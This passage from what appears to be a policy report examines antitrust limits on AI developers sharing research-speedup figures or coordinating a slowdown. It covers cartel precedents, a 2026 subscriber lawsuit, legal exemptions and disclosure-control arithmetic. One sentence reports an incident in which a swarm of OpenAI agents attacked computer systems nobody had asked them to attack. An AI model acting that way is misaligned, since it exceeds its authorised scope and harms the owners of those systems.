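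Because the case settled, no court decided whether the carmakers had broken the law or whether the per se rule applied. The remedy also did little to help victims of smog. In 1973 a federal appeals court ruled that farmers whose crops the pollution had damaged could not claim treble damages, because the alleged conspiracy had not targeted their part of the economy.

The European Commission went further in July 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a cartel with Daimler. Their diesel cars injected a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges and exchanged estimates of average AdBlue consumption. Each could therefore be fairly sure the others would not clean exhaust much better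 than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

The Commission treated this as a restriction by object, even though the companies had not fixed a price. It had never before condemned a cartel solely for limiting technical development, so it cut the fines by 20%. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel. Although AdBlue consumption is an engineering figure, much like a speedup ratio, knowing it helped the companies predict how hard their rivals would compete.

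The Commission also told the carmakers that they could standardise the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the liquid and develop a shared software platform for dosing it. By the same reasoning, AI developers should be able to agree on how to count an agent workday, as long as they don't agree on how many to use.

On the same day in April 2025, the Commission and the UK's CMA announced fines against carmakers over the recycling of old cars. According to the Commission, the companies had agreed for about 15 years not to pay dismantlers for processing scrapped cars, and had told each other details of their individual contracts with dismantlers. The Commission fined 15 carmakers and ACEA, their European trade association, about €458 million, and the CMA fined ten carmakers and two trade bodies £77.7 million. Mercedes-Benz had reported the cartel and avoided both fines.

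The carmakers also agreed not to advertise how much recycled material their new cars contained or how recyclable their cars were, even if they exceeded the 85% that UK rules required. Buyers therefore could not favour the car that did best on recycling, which gave carmakers less reason to exceed the legal minimum. Renault's fine was reduced because it had asked to be let out of the ban on advertising recycled material. ACEA was fined only €500,000, but the Commission held it responsible for organising many of the meetings. The Frontier Model Forum could face the same accusation if members used its meetings to agree on limits.

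The companies in the 2021 and 2025 cases admitted their part in return for lower fines, so the decisions are better evidence of what the authorities will punish than of what the courts will uphold.

### Why a pool should let members publish their own figures

A speedup pool would have a practical reason for forbidding members to publish their own figures. If three of four members published theirs, anyone could work out the fourth member's figure from the pool's average. But the recycling cases suggest that such a ban could itself restrict competition, whatever the pool does with the data. Under the ban, OpenAI would have to stop publishing its ratio of agent to human workdays, and a developer that kept people more closely involved in its research could not prove this to customers who cared about it.

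The comparison with cars is imperfect because recyclability is a feature of the car, whereas few people choose an AI model by how its developer does research. A court or authority might therefore find that the ban had little effect on customers. Still, the pool can avoid most of the risk with a narrower rule that lets each member publish its own figures but requires the collector and the other members to keep them secret. Some confidentiality would be lost whenever a member published.

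### The slowdown call of 2026

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about slowing automated AI development. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support a global effort (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that safety work needed time to catch up. He was also worried by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

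- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, including a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. He did not propose to stop training models, and he gave no figure for how fast progress should be.

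His rivals replied the same day. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, maker of the chatbot Grok, posted "Dario is right." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace the frontier. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman also promised to give evaluators the same access as Anthropic had. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier.

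Altman said two days later that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking for treble damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

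The plaintiffs' only claim is under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. They argue that an agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly restricts output and quality. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that they also do not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns.

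The case rests on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" their agreement. They also allege that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's decision not to wait for one shows intent. The waiver argument is weak, since a company that wants to obey the law might well ask for permission first. If courts treated such requests as a sign of guilt, they would also discourage companies from making them.

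Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, explains that the plaintiffs allege a "quality-adjusted overcharge", in which subscribers pay the same price for a worse product than competition would have given them. This theory of harm is unusual because the plaintiffs do not claim that prices rose. Someone who pays $20 a month for a model that should have been worth $23 loses $3 a month. For ten million subscribers over a year, that would be $360 million, or $1.08 billion after trebling. The plaintiffs are customers, so they at least avoid the problem that defeated the farmers in the smog litigation.

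Timing is a more serious difficulty for the plaintiffs, who concede that an agreement made in September would not yet have affected the products on sale. An agreement can break Section 1 before anyone carries it out, but nobody can collect damages for a loss that has not happened. The plaintiffs argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models. That argument helps their request for a court order more than their claim for money.

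If the developers' speedup figures all fell from about 2 to 1.5 soon after September, with no technical reason, the plaintiffs could use the drop to estimate how much improvement was lost. If the figures kept rising, the defendants could use them to argue that nobody had slowed down.

The companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four, but none had answered the complaint. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' on 15 October. The initial case conference is set for 23 December. No judge had certified a class of subscribers or ruled on any part of the claim by early October.

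### Do public replies amount to an agreement?

Companies can make an illegal agreement in public, and under *Interstate Circuit* plaintiffs don't have to prove that the companies spoke directly. They can argue that Amodei's essay served the same purpose as the cinema manager's letter in that case. The July statement also helps them, because slowing down alone would be against each company's interest, and courts treat acting against self-interest as a "plus factor" that suggests an agreement. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

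But the film distributors received specific demands and largely complied. Amodei's second step has no number, date or method of measurement, so it is hard to say how a company would comply with it. Musk's three words express an opinion about the essay. Altman's clearest promise was to admit evaluators, which does not oblige OpenAI to slow down.

*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which the Supreme Court set the standard for complaints like this one, also favours the defendants. Customers had accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. They cited a newspaper interview in which the head of one company said competing there might turn "a quick dollar" but would not be right. The Court dismissed the case because each company could have reached the same decision alone. AI executives who fear the same danger could also each conclude, without any agreement,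 that the industry should slow down.

The replies alone are therefore probably too vague to prove an agreement to slow research. The working group's discussions matter more. If its members discussed only how to test models, the plaintiffs have little evidence of such an agreement. If they also exchanged speedup figures and discussed how much to automate research or when to release models, the public statements would seem to confirm a private understanding. The case against SpaceXAI seems weakest, since Lehane's account of the earlier work named only Anthropic and Google DeepMind as OpenAI's partners.

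A company can also face charges for inviting a rival to limit competition, even if the rival never accepts. In 2006 Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had used a call with investors to propose ending a price war with its only rival. The Commission did not have to prove that the rival agreed, because the statute it enforces is broader than Section 1. Private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* cannot sue under that statute.

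In Europe, a concerted practice can be enough, but the authorities would still have to show that the statements reduced uncertainty about what the companies would do, and "Dario is right" does not reduce it much.

### Can safety justify a slowdown?

US courts have little sympathy for the argument that competition is dangerous. The main case is *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices until a customer had chosen one of them. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap, careless designs and put the public at risk. The Supreme Court rejected the defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that the rule of reason covers only a restraint's effect on competition, and does not allow a defence based on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". It added that making exceptions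 for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", a choice only Congress could make.

The *Professional Engineers* ruling is a serious problem for an agreed slowdown, because the case for one is that competition makes developers move too fast. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which Karpf considers the current leader. Under the ruling, a court could condemn the agreement even if the concern behind it was sincere, without deciding which motive mattered more.

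Developers would do better to argue that a particular safety rule improves competition. Customers cannot easily test whether an AI agent will sabotage their systems, so a common test could help them compare products and give them the confidence to buy. US courts generally judge such product standards under the rule of reason. The test might delay a model's release by two months, but that delay would be a side effect of a safety rule. A cap on research speed, however, would apply even to a developer whose models passed every test. Amodei's second step combines common safety standards with limits on progress, and the standards would be much easier to defend.

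EU law gives developers somewhat more room, since safer models could count as a benefit to consumers under Article 101(3). But an agreement among most of the leading developers to a general slowdown would have trouble meeting the article's other conditions, especially the requirement that the agreement be indispensable, if governments could set the limit themselves.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more limited kind of slowdown in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their proposal, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some research and development, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. All of them analyse the danger and resume only when their safety measures meet a set threshold. Felstead includes such a pause in his list of useful safety collaborations because it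 would give developers time to investigate a problem without a rival overtaking them.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a coordinated pause and warned that antitrust law could be an obstacle. The legal risk depends mostly on who decides that developers must pause.

| Version | How the pause happens | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Lawful if the decisions are truly independent |
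| Pausing agreement | Developers promise one another to pause | An agreement between rivals to restrict research, so high risk |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests all the models, and developers agree to pause if any fails | Similar risk, with the auditor as a possible hub |
| Legal requirement | The law requires the tests and the pause | Lowest risk, because the companies do not set the limit |

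A pause after a failed test is easier to defend than a permanent speed limit because it has a specific cause and an end. That advantage would shrink if developers used a speedup figure as the trigger, for example by agreeing to pause whenever any member's research went three times as fast as before. The figure would measure competitive effort as well as danger, and each member would have a commercial interest in where the others set the threshold.

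### Measuring automation without agreeing to limit it

A developer accused of using a speedup pool to coordinate a slowdown could answer that measuring automation doesn't stop anyone from automating. That is a good defense if it is true. Members could double their computing budgets the day after reporting, and seeing the figures might even lead them to do so. Officials also need the figures for purposes unrelated to a slowdown, such as emergency planning.

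Amodei's plan makes the question harder to answer because he describes embedded evaluators as the key step for "verifiability of any pacing commitments". The evaluators would also report incidents and assess models. But if they supplied the pool's figures too, a plaintiff could quote that passage to argue that everyone understood the measurements were meant to verify pacing commitments.

Developers can therefore protect a pool by keeping it separate from any talks about pace. Its rules should set no target or ceiling and impose no consequence on a member that reports a high figure. The employees who supply the data should not also negotiate with rivals over a slowdown. Members do not need each other's individual figures to inform the public, but they would need them, or something close, to catch a rival breaking an agreement to slow down. Sending these figures to all members would undermine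 the pool's defence.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) described steps that Anthropic was taking alone and proposed a law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Under such a law, developers could report their speedup figures to a regulator enforcing a public limit, and would not need to report them to each other.

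## Which legal protections are available?

No law yet requires developers to report speedup figures, so those that want to pool them voluntarily need some protection against antitrust suits. The strongest kind is an exemption, a law that places the exchange outside the antitrust rules. A safe harbour is a rule or official statement that protects conduct meeting set conditions from challenge by anyone, or at least by government agencies. Between 2023 and 2024, US antitrust agencies withdrew the two official safe harbours relevant to information exchange. Several other protections remain, though none was designed for speedup figures.

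### What the agencies withdrew

The safe harbour that would have suited a speedup pool best came from health care. In 1996 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a revised set of policy statements for hospitals, doctors and insurers. Statement 6 covered exchanges of price and cost information. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the agencies would not challenge a survey that met these conditions:

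- A third party, such as a consultant or trade association, ran the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it.
- The results did not let readers work out any one provider's prices or pay.

Lawyers in other industries also used Statement 6 as a guide. *The Prompt* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, quotes one specialist as saying that many lawyers relied on the statement for nearly three decades, and relied on it more than on the agencies' general guidelines.

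Suppose five developers had sent their 2026 staff-survey results to an accounting firm, which published a simple average in May 2027. Each developer would have counted for 20%, so the survey would have met the numerical conditions. Four developers would have been too few. A survey of five could also have failed if the firm had weighted the average by research spending and one developer had accounted for 30% of that spending. Whether five contributors are enough to hide each developer's figure is a separate statistical question.

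The Justice Department withdrew the health care statements in February 2023, calling them too permissive on subjects such as information sharing, and the FTC followed in July. Officials argued that modern software can learn more from old, combined data than people could in the 1990s. Yet the department's 2026 settlement with Agri Stats set looser limits than Statement 6 on the number of contributors, their shares and the age of the data, so the Statement 6 numbers still seem a cautious starting point.

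The second safe harbour was in the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* of 2000, which applied to all industries. One of its "safety zones" covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of each affected market. Another covered joint research's effects on innovation, if at least three independent rivals outside the collaboration had the means and the incentive to do similar research. Neither zone protected price fixing or other conduct that is illegal per se.

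A speedup pool would probably not have qualified for either zone. Officials would want all the leading developers to join, and each one that joined would increase the pool's market share and leave fewer comparable rivals outside it. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, calls the research zone "comparatively narrow, static, and under-theorized".

The agencies withdrew these guidelines on 11 December 2024 (Cadwalader, 2026). Felstead (2026) reports in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how Sherman Act law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented as an FTC commissioner and now chairs the agency, has since said that his predecessors acted "entirely out of spite and resentment", according to the FTC.

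### The 2026 inquiry

On 23 February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. The Justice Department's announcement (2026) listed "information and data sharing" among the topics for comment. They first set a deadline of 24 April, but the comment period ended in late May, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ, FTC Must Update Antitrust Guidelines to Uphold Sherman Act* (2026).

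Several commenters raised AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for guidance on AI safety and security collaboration. The American Action Forum suggested a new safety zone for information exchanges, which could cap any one company's share. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that most of the harm from unclear rules is invisible, because companies drop or shrink joint projects before anyone outside hears of them. That is plausible, but such harm is very hard to measure.

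The agencies do not appear to have issued replacement guidelines. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) noted in August that the agencies had published nothing on AI security collaboration. Antitrust specialists were still asking for guidance in mid-November.

### Protection for joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is the most useful US protection that a pool could claim without official approval. Congress passed the original version in 1984 to encourage joint research by companies that feared treble damages. The Act protects joint ventures, which it defines to include "the collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information".

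Courts must judge a covered venture under the rule of reason, but they would probably judge a pool that way anyway. The larger benefit is a limit on damages. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, plaintiffs can recover only their actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of treble damages. The limit also applies to claims under state antitrust law. The government publishes the members' names and the venture's general purpose, so a secret pool could not get this protection.

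Whether a speedup pool would qualify is uncertain. Developers could present it as a joint study of how AI changes research, which fits the definition fairly well. A plaintiff could reply that "research information" means scientific findings and that a speedup ratio is business data. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify. A pool would have a better chance if its collector analysed the data to answer a research question than if the collector only circulated an average.

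The Act does not protect exchanges among competitors of information about costs, prices, sales or profitability, unless the venture reasonably requires that information. Capital share is a cost figure, so a pool that included it would have to justify asking for it. The pool could argue that the collector needs capital share to measure automation, but that would not justify showing it to the other members. The Act also excludes most agreements that restrict members' separate research, so it would not protect an agreement to slow down.

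Just Security objects that the notification process rarely suits AI security work, because researchers may need to warn each other about a threat before anyone can draft a contract. This is a good objection when warnings are urgent, but a pool that reported once a year could easily put its rules in writing before sharing anything.

Since 2004 the Act has also limited damages for organisations that develop technical standards, provided they use open and balanced procedures. This could help a body that wrote a common definition of an agent workday. However, the limit doesn't cover the companies taking part, so OpenAI or Anthropic could still face treble damages.

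### Asking the agencies in advance

Before starting a pool, developers could describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. According to ProMarket, plans to share business information are among the most frequent subjects of these requests. In 2000, the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it would not challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats. The plan excluded prices and other competitively sensitive subjects.

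The FTC offers advisory opinions. The commissioners answer questions that are novel or of significant public interest, and the agency's staff may answer others. If the commissioners later withdraw one of their opinions, the FTC will not act against a company that disclosed all the relevant facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and stopped the conduct promptly when told to. A staff opinion does not bind the commissioners.

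Just Security points out that both procedures often take months. Developers who pool information once a year could wait that long, but they would have to plan carefully because the answer covers only the facts they disclose. If they told the department that they would publish one yearly average and later switched to monthly figures for each type of research, they could no longer rely on its letter.

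### Why agency approval does not stop private suits

A business review letter states what the Justice Department intends to do, but it does not bind courts and cannot take away private plaintiffs' right to sue under the Clayton Act. Suppose the department cleared a speedup pool in 2027, and two developers then delayed their next models after seeing the pool's average. Their subscribers could still sue, as subscribers did in September 2026 over the alleged slowdown agreement. The judge might find the letter persuasive but could still rule against the developers. State attorneys general could sue too because, as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, federal enforcement policy does not bind them.

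The letter would still be worth having because it would make a federal suit or criminal prosecution much less likely, which would also discourage some private suits. Private plaintiffs often sue after the government does because they can build on its investigation. If the government wins at trial, its judgment can also count as initial proof in their case.

Agencies can change their policy, as they did when they withdrew Statement 6. An exemption passed by Congress is more durable and binds courts and private plaintiffs as well as the agencies.

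Cybersecurity provides a precedent. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Many companies remained uncertain, and in December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. According to Just Security, the Act may have changed little about what antitrust law allowed, but it made companies much more certain about what was allowed.

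### The cybersecurity exemption

The 2015 Act lets companies exchange signs of an attack and ways to defend against it without breaking federal antitrust law or state laws consistent with it. A speedup figure is not a sign of an attack or a way to defend against one. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers some relevant research shared between AI developers, but the argument is much stronger for a newly discovered way of stealing a model than for an estimate of research productivity. The Act also does not protect exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning".

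The exemption is also temporary. The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it through short extensions, one of which ran until 30 September 2026. A company that wanted to rely on the exemption now would first have to check that Congress had renewed the Act again.

### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when conditions may threaten national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against federal antitrust claims, including private ones, and against claims under similar state laws. The government has used this power to secure shipping for the military and, during the Covid-19 pandemic, to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, but section 708 is permanent.

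This would protect a speedup pool better than a business review letter would, but it would bring close government control. Officials must supervise the meetings and keep records. The attorney general must also find that the government could not reasonably achieve the same purpose through a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement. That finding could be hard to justify, because each developer could report to the government separately. Developers would have to show that officials needed something only a joint effort could provide, such as a common method for detecting an emergency.

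### Joint petitions to government

Companies may also work together to influence the government. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court cases from 1961 and 1965, a genuine joint petition does not break the Sherman Act even if the companies hope it will hurt a competitor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could therefore jointly ask Congress to require speedup reports, or propose a definition of an agent workday to federal officials.

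The protection covers the petition but not everything the companies do while preparing it. If the three developers privately exchanged their current compute plans while drafting the proposal, a plaintiff could challenge that exchange separately.

The antitrust immunity for lobbying government may not cover lobbying inside a private standards body. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited new members to a private association to vote to keep plastic pipes out of its model code. Many state and local governments routinely adopted the code as law, but the Supreme Court still refused to protect the companies' conduct. Developers that recruited members to a private body to get a speedup definition that favoured their own models would face the same problem.

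### Protection in Europe

The EU exempts some joint research from Article 101 under a regulation that runs until June 2035. Competing companies qualify only if their combined share of the relevant markets is at most 25% when they make the agreement, and all of them must normally have access to the final results. The UK has a similar exemption. A speedup pool would be a poor fit, because its members would not develop anything together and would probably have more than 25% of the market. They would then have to prove that the pool met the conditions of Article 101(3).

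Companies can also ask the European Commission for informal guidance on new or unresolved questions. The Commission may decline, but if it answers, it will not normally fine a company that relies on its letter in good faith. The letter does not bind national courts, so private claimants can still seek damages. Research speedup information is unfamiliar enough that a request would be worth trying.

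| Protection | Would a speedup pool fit? | Effect on private claims |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Possibly, if it is a genuine research project | Limits damages to actual loss, after notification |
| Business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | Yes, if the agencies agree to answer | None directly |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | No | Exempts qualifying exchanges, if in force |
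| Defense Production Act agreement | Possibly, with a government sponsor | Gives a complete defence for approved conduct |
| Petitioning protection | Only for joint requests to government | Bars antitrust claims based on the petition |
| EU research exemption | Probably not | Protects qualifying agreements |
| EU guidance letter | Yes, if the Commission agrees to answer | None directly |

### The proposed AI exemption

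Congress was already considering an exemption when Amodei asked for a narrow waiver in September. In June, Republican representative Bob Latta proposed adding a section on "Collaboration on frontier model risks" to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). On 23 July, a bipartisan group of four members of Congress, including Latta, introduced a revised version as a separate bill (U.S. Senate, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026).

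The bill's sponsors put most emphasis on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. According to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Just Security reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum have discussed how to identify distillation but, because of antitrust concerns, not how to counter it. The article's writers drafted an earlier proposal on the subject and their organisation advised the bill's sponsors, so it is not a neutral source.

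The bill would let companies exchange information about listed AI security risks. To reduce those risks, they could also agree to delay developing or releasing AI, if they first notified the Justice Department. They would not have to wait for its approval.

One listed risk is AI that improves itself, or greatly helps to improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of serious harm. The harms include weapons development, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control. A speedup pool could therefore qualify if it helped developers judge whether automated research was becoming dangerous. It would have to meet several conditions:

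- The members must act in good faith, and no more than an insubstantial part of their purpose may be something else. A pool that also helped members plan their computing budgets would probably fail.
- A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable controls against other uses. The safety team could not simply forward the results to the people who set prices.
- The exemption does not permit exchanges of price or cost information. It would probably not cover capital share, or OpenAI's figure for daily agent use in dollars.
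- A company that claims the exemption must prove that it qualifies. It could still face a lawsuit, with treble damages if its defence failed.

Unlike the 2015 cybersecurity law, the bill does not expressly exclude exchanges about future competitive planning. A developer that could prove a security purpose could try to use the bill to share an unpublished forecast date for full automation. Rivals would learn the date immediately, but officials and researchers would benefit only if the companies also released it. The bill does not require companies to average or delay the figures they share, and it would not reduce the competitive harm a developer could suffer by disclosing them.

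The July bill covers self-improving AI only if it creates a "substantial risk" of harm. This is narrower than the June amendment's "reasonable risk" standard, and the difference matters for speedup figures. The bill is otherwise more generous to companies. Under the amendment, they would have lost their protection if the attorney general or the FTC determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The bill leaves more of that decision to the courts, although the attorney general can still seek an order to stop conduct likely to increase AI security risks overall.

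Senators also tried to add an exemption to the defence bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that they had secured a narrow one earlier in the year. The separate Senate bill has one co-sponsor, and its entry in AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action after its introduction.

### The dispute over an exemption

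Felstead supports narrow new protection. He suggests amending the joint research law to allow temporary limits on development in response to specific dangers, or passing an exemption modelled on the cybersecurity law. Without new legislation, the agencies could reissue their guidelines with explicit safe harbours for AI safety research. He thinks a law requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds would be the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem of a pause, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The same reasoning applies to a law requiring each developer to report its speedup figures to the government.

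The Trump administration has been sceptical. On 15 September, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that regulation could keep out new competitors while the exemption let established companies cooperate. He gave this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His objection is strongest against an exemption for limits on development. It is weaker against guidance for a pool that only measures automation, and Ferguson himself wants new guidelines on collaboration.

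Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, a larger request than Amodei's narrow waiver. "Moat-digging" here means protecting an established company from competition. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports a more open position from a senior US official, who said that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before deciding whether these collaborations were a problem.

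Critics outside the government also oppose an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins is less hostile to the companies but also doubts that they need a waiver for all their joint work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate suggests. He is probably right about measurement, since companies that pool old, combined figures could use the joint research law and ask for a business review letter, but companies that agree to limit research speed have far fewer options.

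In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust specialists whether rivals that slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would be enough. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because agencies can correct it more easily than Congress can correct a law. That flexibility is useful in a fast-changing field, but it also means companies cannot rely on guidance for long.

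The Chamber did not publish the number of responses or name the respondents, so its survey is weak evidence of what antitrust lawyers think in general. The survey also asked about slowing or coordinating releases, not about sharing measurements. Several respondents suggested business review letters. A pool for sharing speedup measurements would be an easier first request for such a letter than a slowdown, because its members could promise not to limit anyone's research.

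## Does averaging hide each developer's figure?

Suppose five frontier developers, A to E, report that AI makes their research 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.6 times as fast, and a collector publishes only the mean, 2.0. An outsider can't tell from the mean what any one company reported. But the developers themselves have the most to gain from finding out, and each already knows one of the five figures.

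### What members can work out

Developer A can subtract its own 1.3 from the total of 10.0, which leaves 8.7 for the other four, an average of 2.175. At least one rival must therefore have reported 2.175 or more. Developer E can subtract its 3.6 and learn that its rivals average only 1.6. Neither learns any one rival's figure, but A learns that it is behind its rivals' average and E learns that it is well ahead.

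A change in membership reveals much more. Suppose E joined late, and the first four members had recently published a mean of 1.6. Their total was 4 × 1.6 = 6.4, and the new total is 5 × 2.0 = 10.0. The difference is 3.6, so anyone who reads both announcements can work out E's figure. The same subtraction works when a member leaves.

The result is exact only if the other figures have not changed. If each of the first four figures had risen by 0.1, the new mean would be 2.08 and the subtraction would give 4.0. A yearly pool in a fast-moving field therefore has some protection, although a rival that knows roughly how much everyone has sped up can correct for those changes.

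Members who publish their own figures also expose the rest. If C, D and E publish theirs, anyone can work out that A and B average 1.4, and A can work out that B reported 1.5. If B then publishes as well, everyone can work out A's figure. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024), a guide for statistical offices, describes an extreme case in its chapter *Magnitude tabular data*. If 99 of the 100 companies behind a total are on the stock market and must publish their accounts, anyone can calculate the hundredth company's figure. A speedup pool could forbid its members to publish, but a ban carries its own antitrust risk.

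Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, measured how much an average reveals about one contributor. When one contributor (the snooper) tries to infer another's figure from the average, the remaining contributors' figures help protect it. The paper calls these contributors "spectators", and a pool of five has three of them. If the figures follow a bell curve, the paper's formula implies that seeing the average of that pool reduces the snooper's uncertainty about the target's figure (the standard deviation) by about 13%. With one spectator the reduction is 29%, and with none the snooper learns the figure exactly.

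The 13% figure may understate the loss, because the calculation assumes that the snooper knows nothing about any particular rival. Frontier developers study one another closely, and a company that publishes its figure no longer counts as a spectator. Baccarini and colleagues recommend at least six contributors besides the snooper to meet the looser of their two privacy targets, but a pool of five has only four.

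### The rules statistical offices use

Statistical offices have the same problem whenever a few companies make up most of an industry, so they usually test each total before publishing it. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), guidance for UK government statisticians, describes the same main tests as the handbook.

| Test | A total is safe if | Result for the five developers |
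|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | Enough companies contribute (usually three in the handbook; UK guidance cites a law that uses five) | Passes both, but four members would have failed the UK test |
| Dominance rule | The largest contributors stay below a set share, such as 60% for the top one or 90% for the top two | Passes: E has 36%, and E and D together have 56% |
| p% rule | The total minus the two largest figures is at least p% of the largest (p is typically 5 to 25) | Passes: 4.4 is 122% of 3.6 |

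Five contributors would also have met the minimum in the health care safety zone that US agencies withdrew in 2023. Yet the five-developer average revealed E's exact figure when E joined, because E's rivals compared the totals from before and after. The tests in the table cover only one total at a time.

UK guidance calls this "disclosure by differencing" and advises offices to keep the same categories from one release to the next. A pool could similarly hold back newcomers until at least three can join together, so that nobody could isolate a single newcomer's figure. If only two joined, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. However, there may not be three more frontier developers to admit.

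The dominance rule gives speedup figures little protection because it was designed for quantities such as sales, where one company may be a hundred times the size of another, and speedups are much closer together. If the other four figures stayed the same, E would have to report more than 9.6 to exceed 60% of the total. A dominance limit is more useful if the pool weights its average by research spending, since one large company could then account for most of the average.

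The p% rule is designed to stop one contributor from estimating another's figure. The second-largest contributor, here D, is best placed to do this. By subtracting its own 2.0 from the total, D learns that E reported at most 8.0, which is too far above E's actual 3.6 to be much use. But D can lower that limit if it assumes that AI tools don't slow research down. A, B and C must then have reported at least 1 each, or 3.0 together, so E reported at most 5.0.

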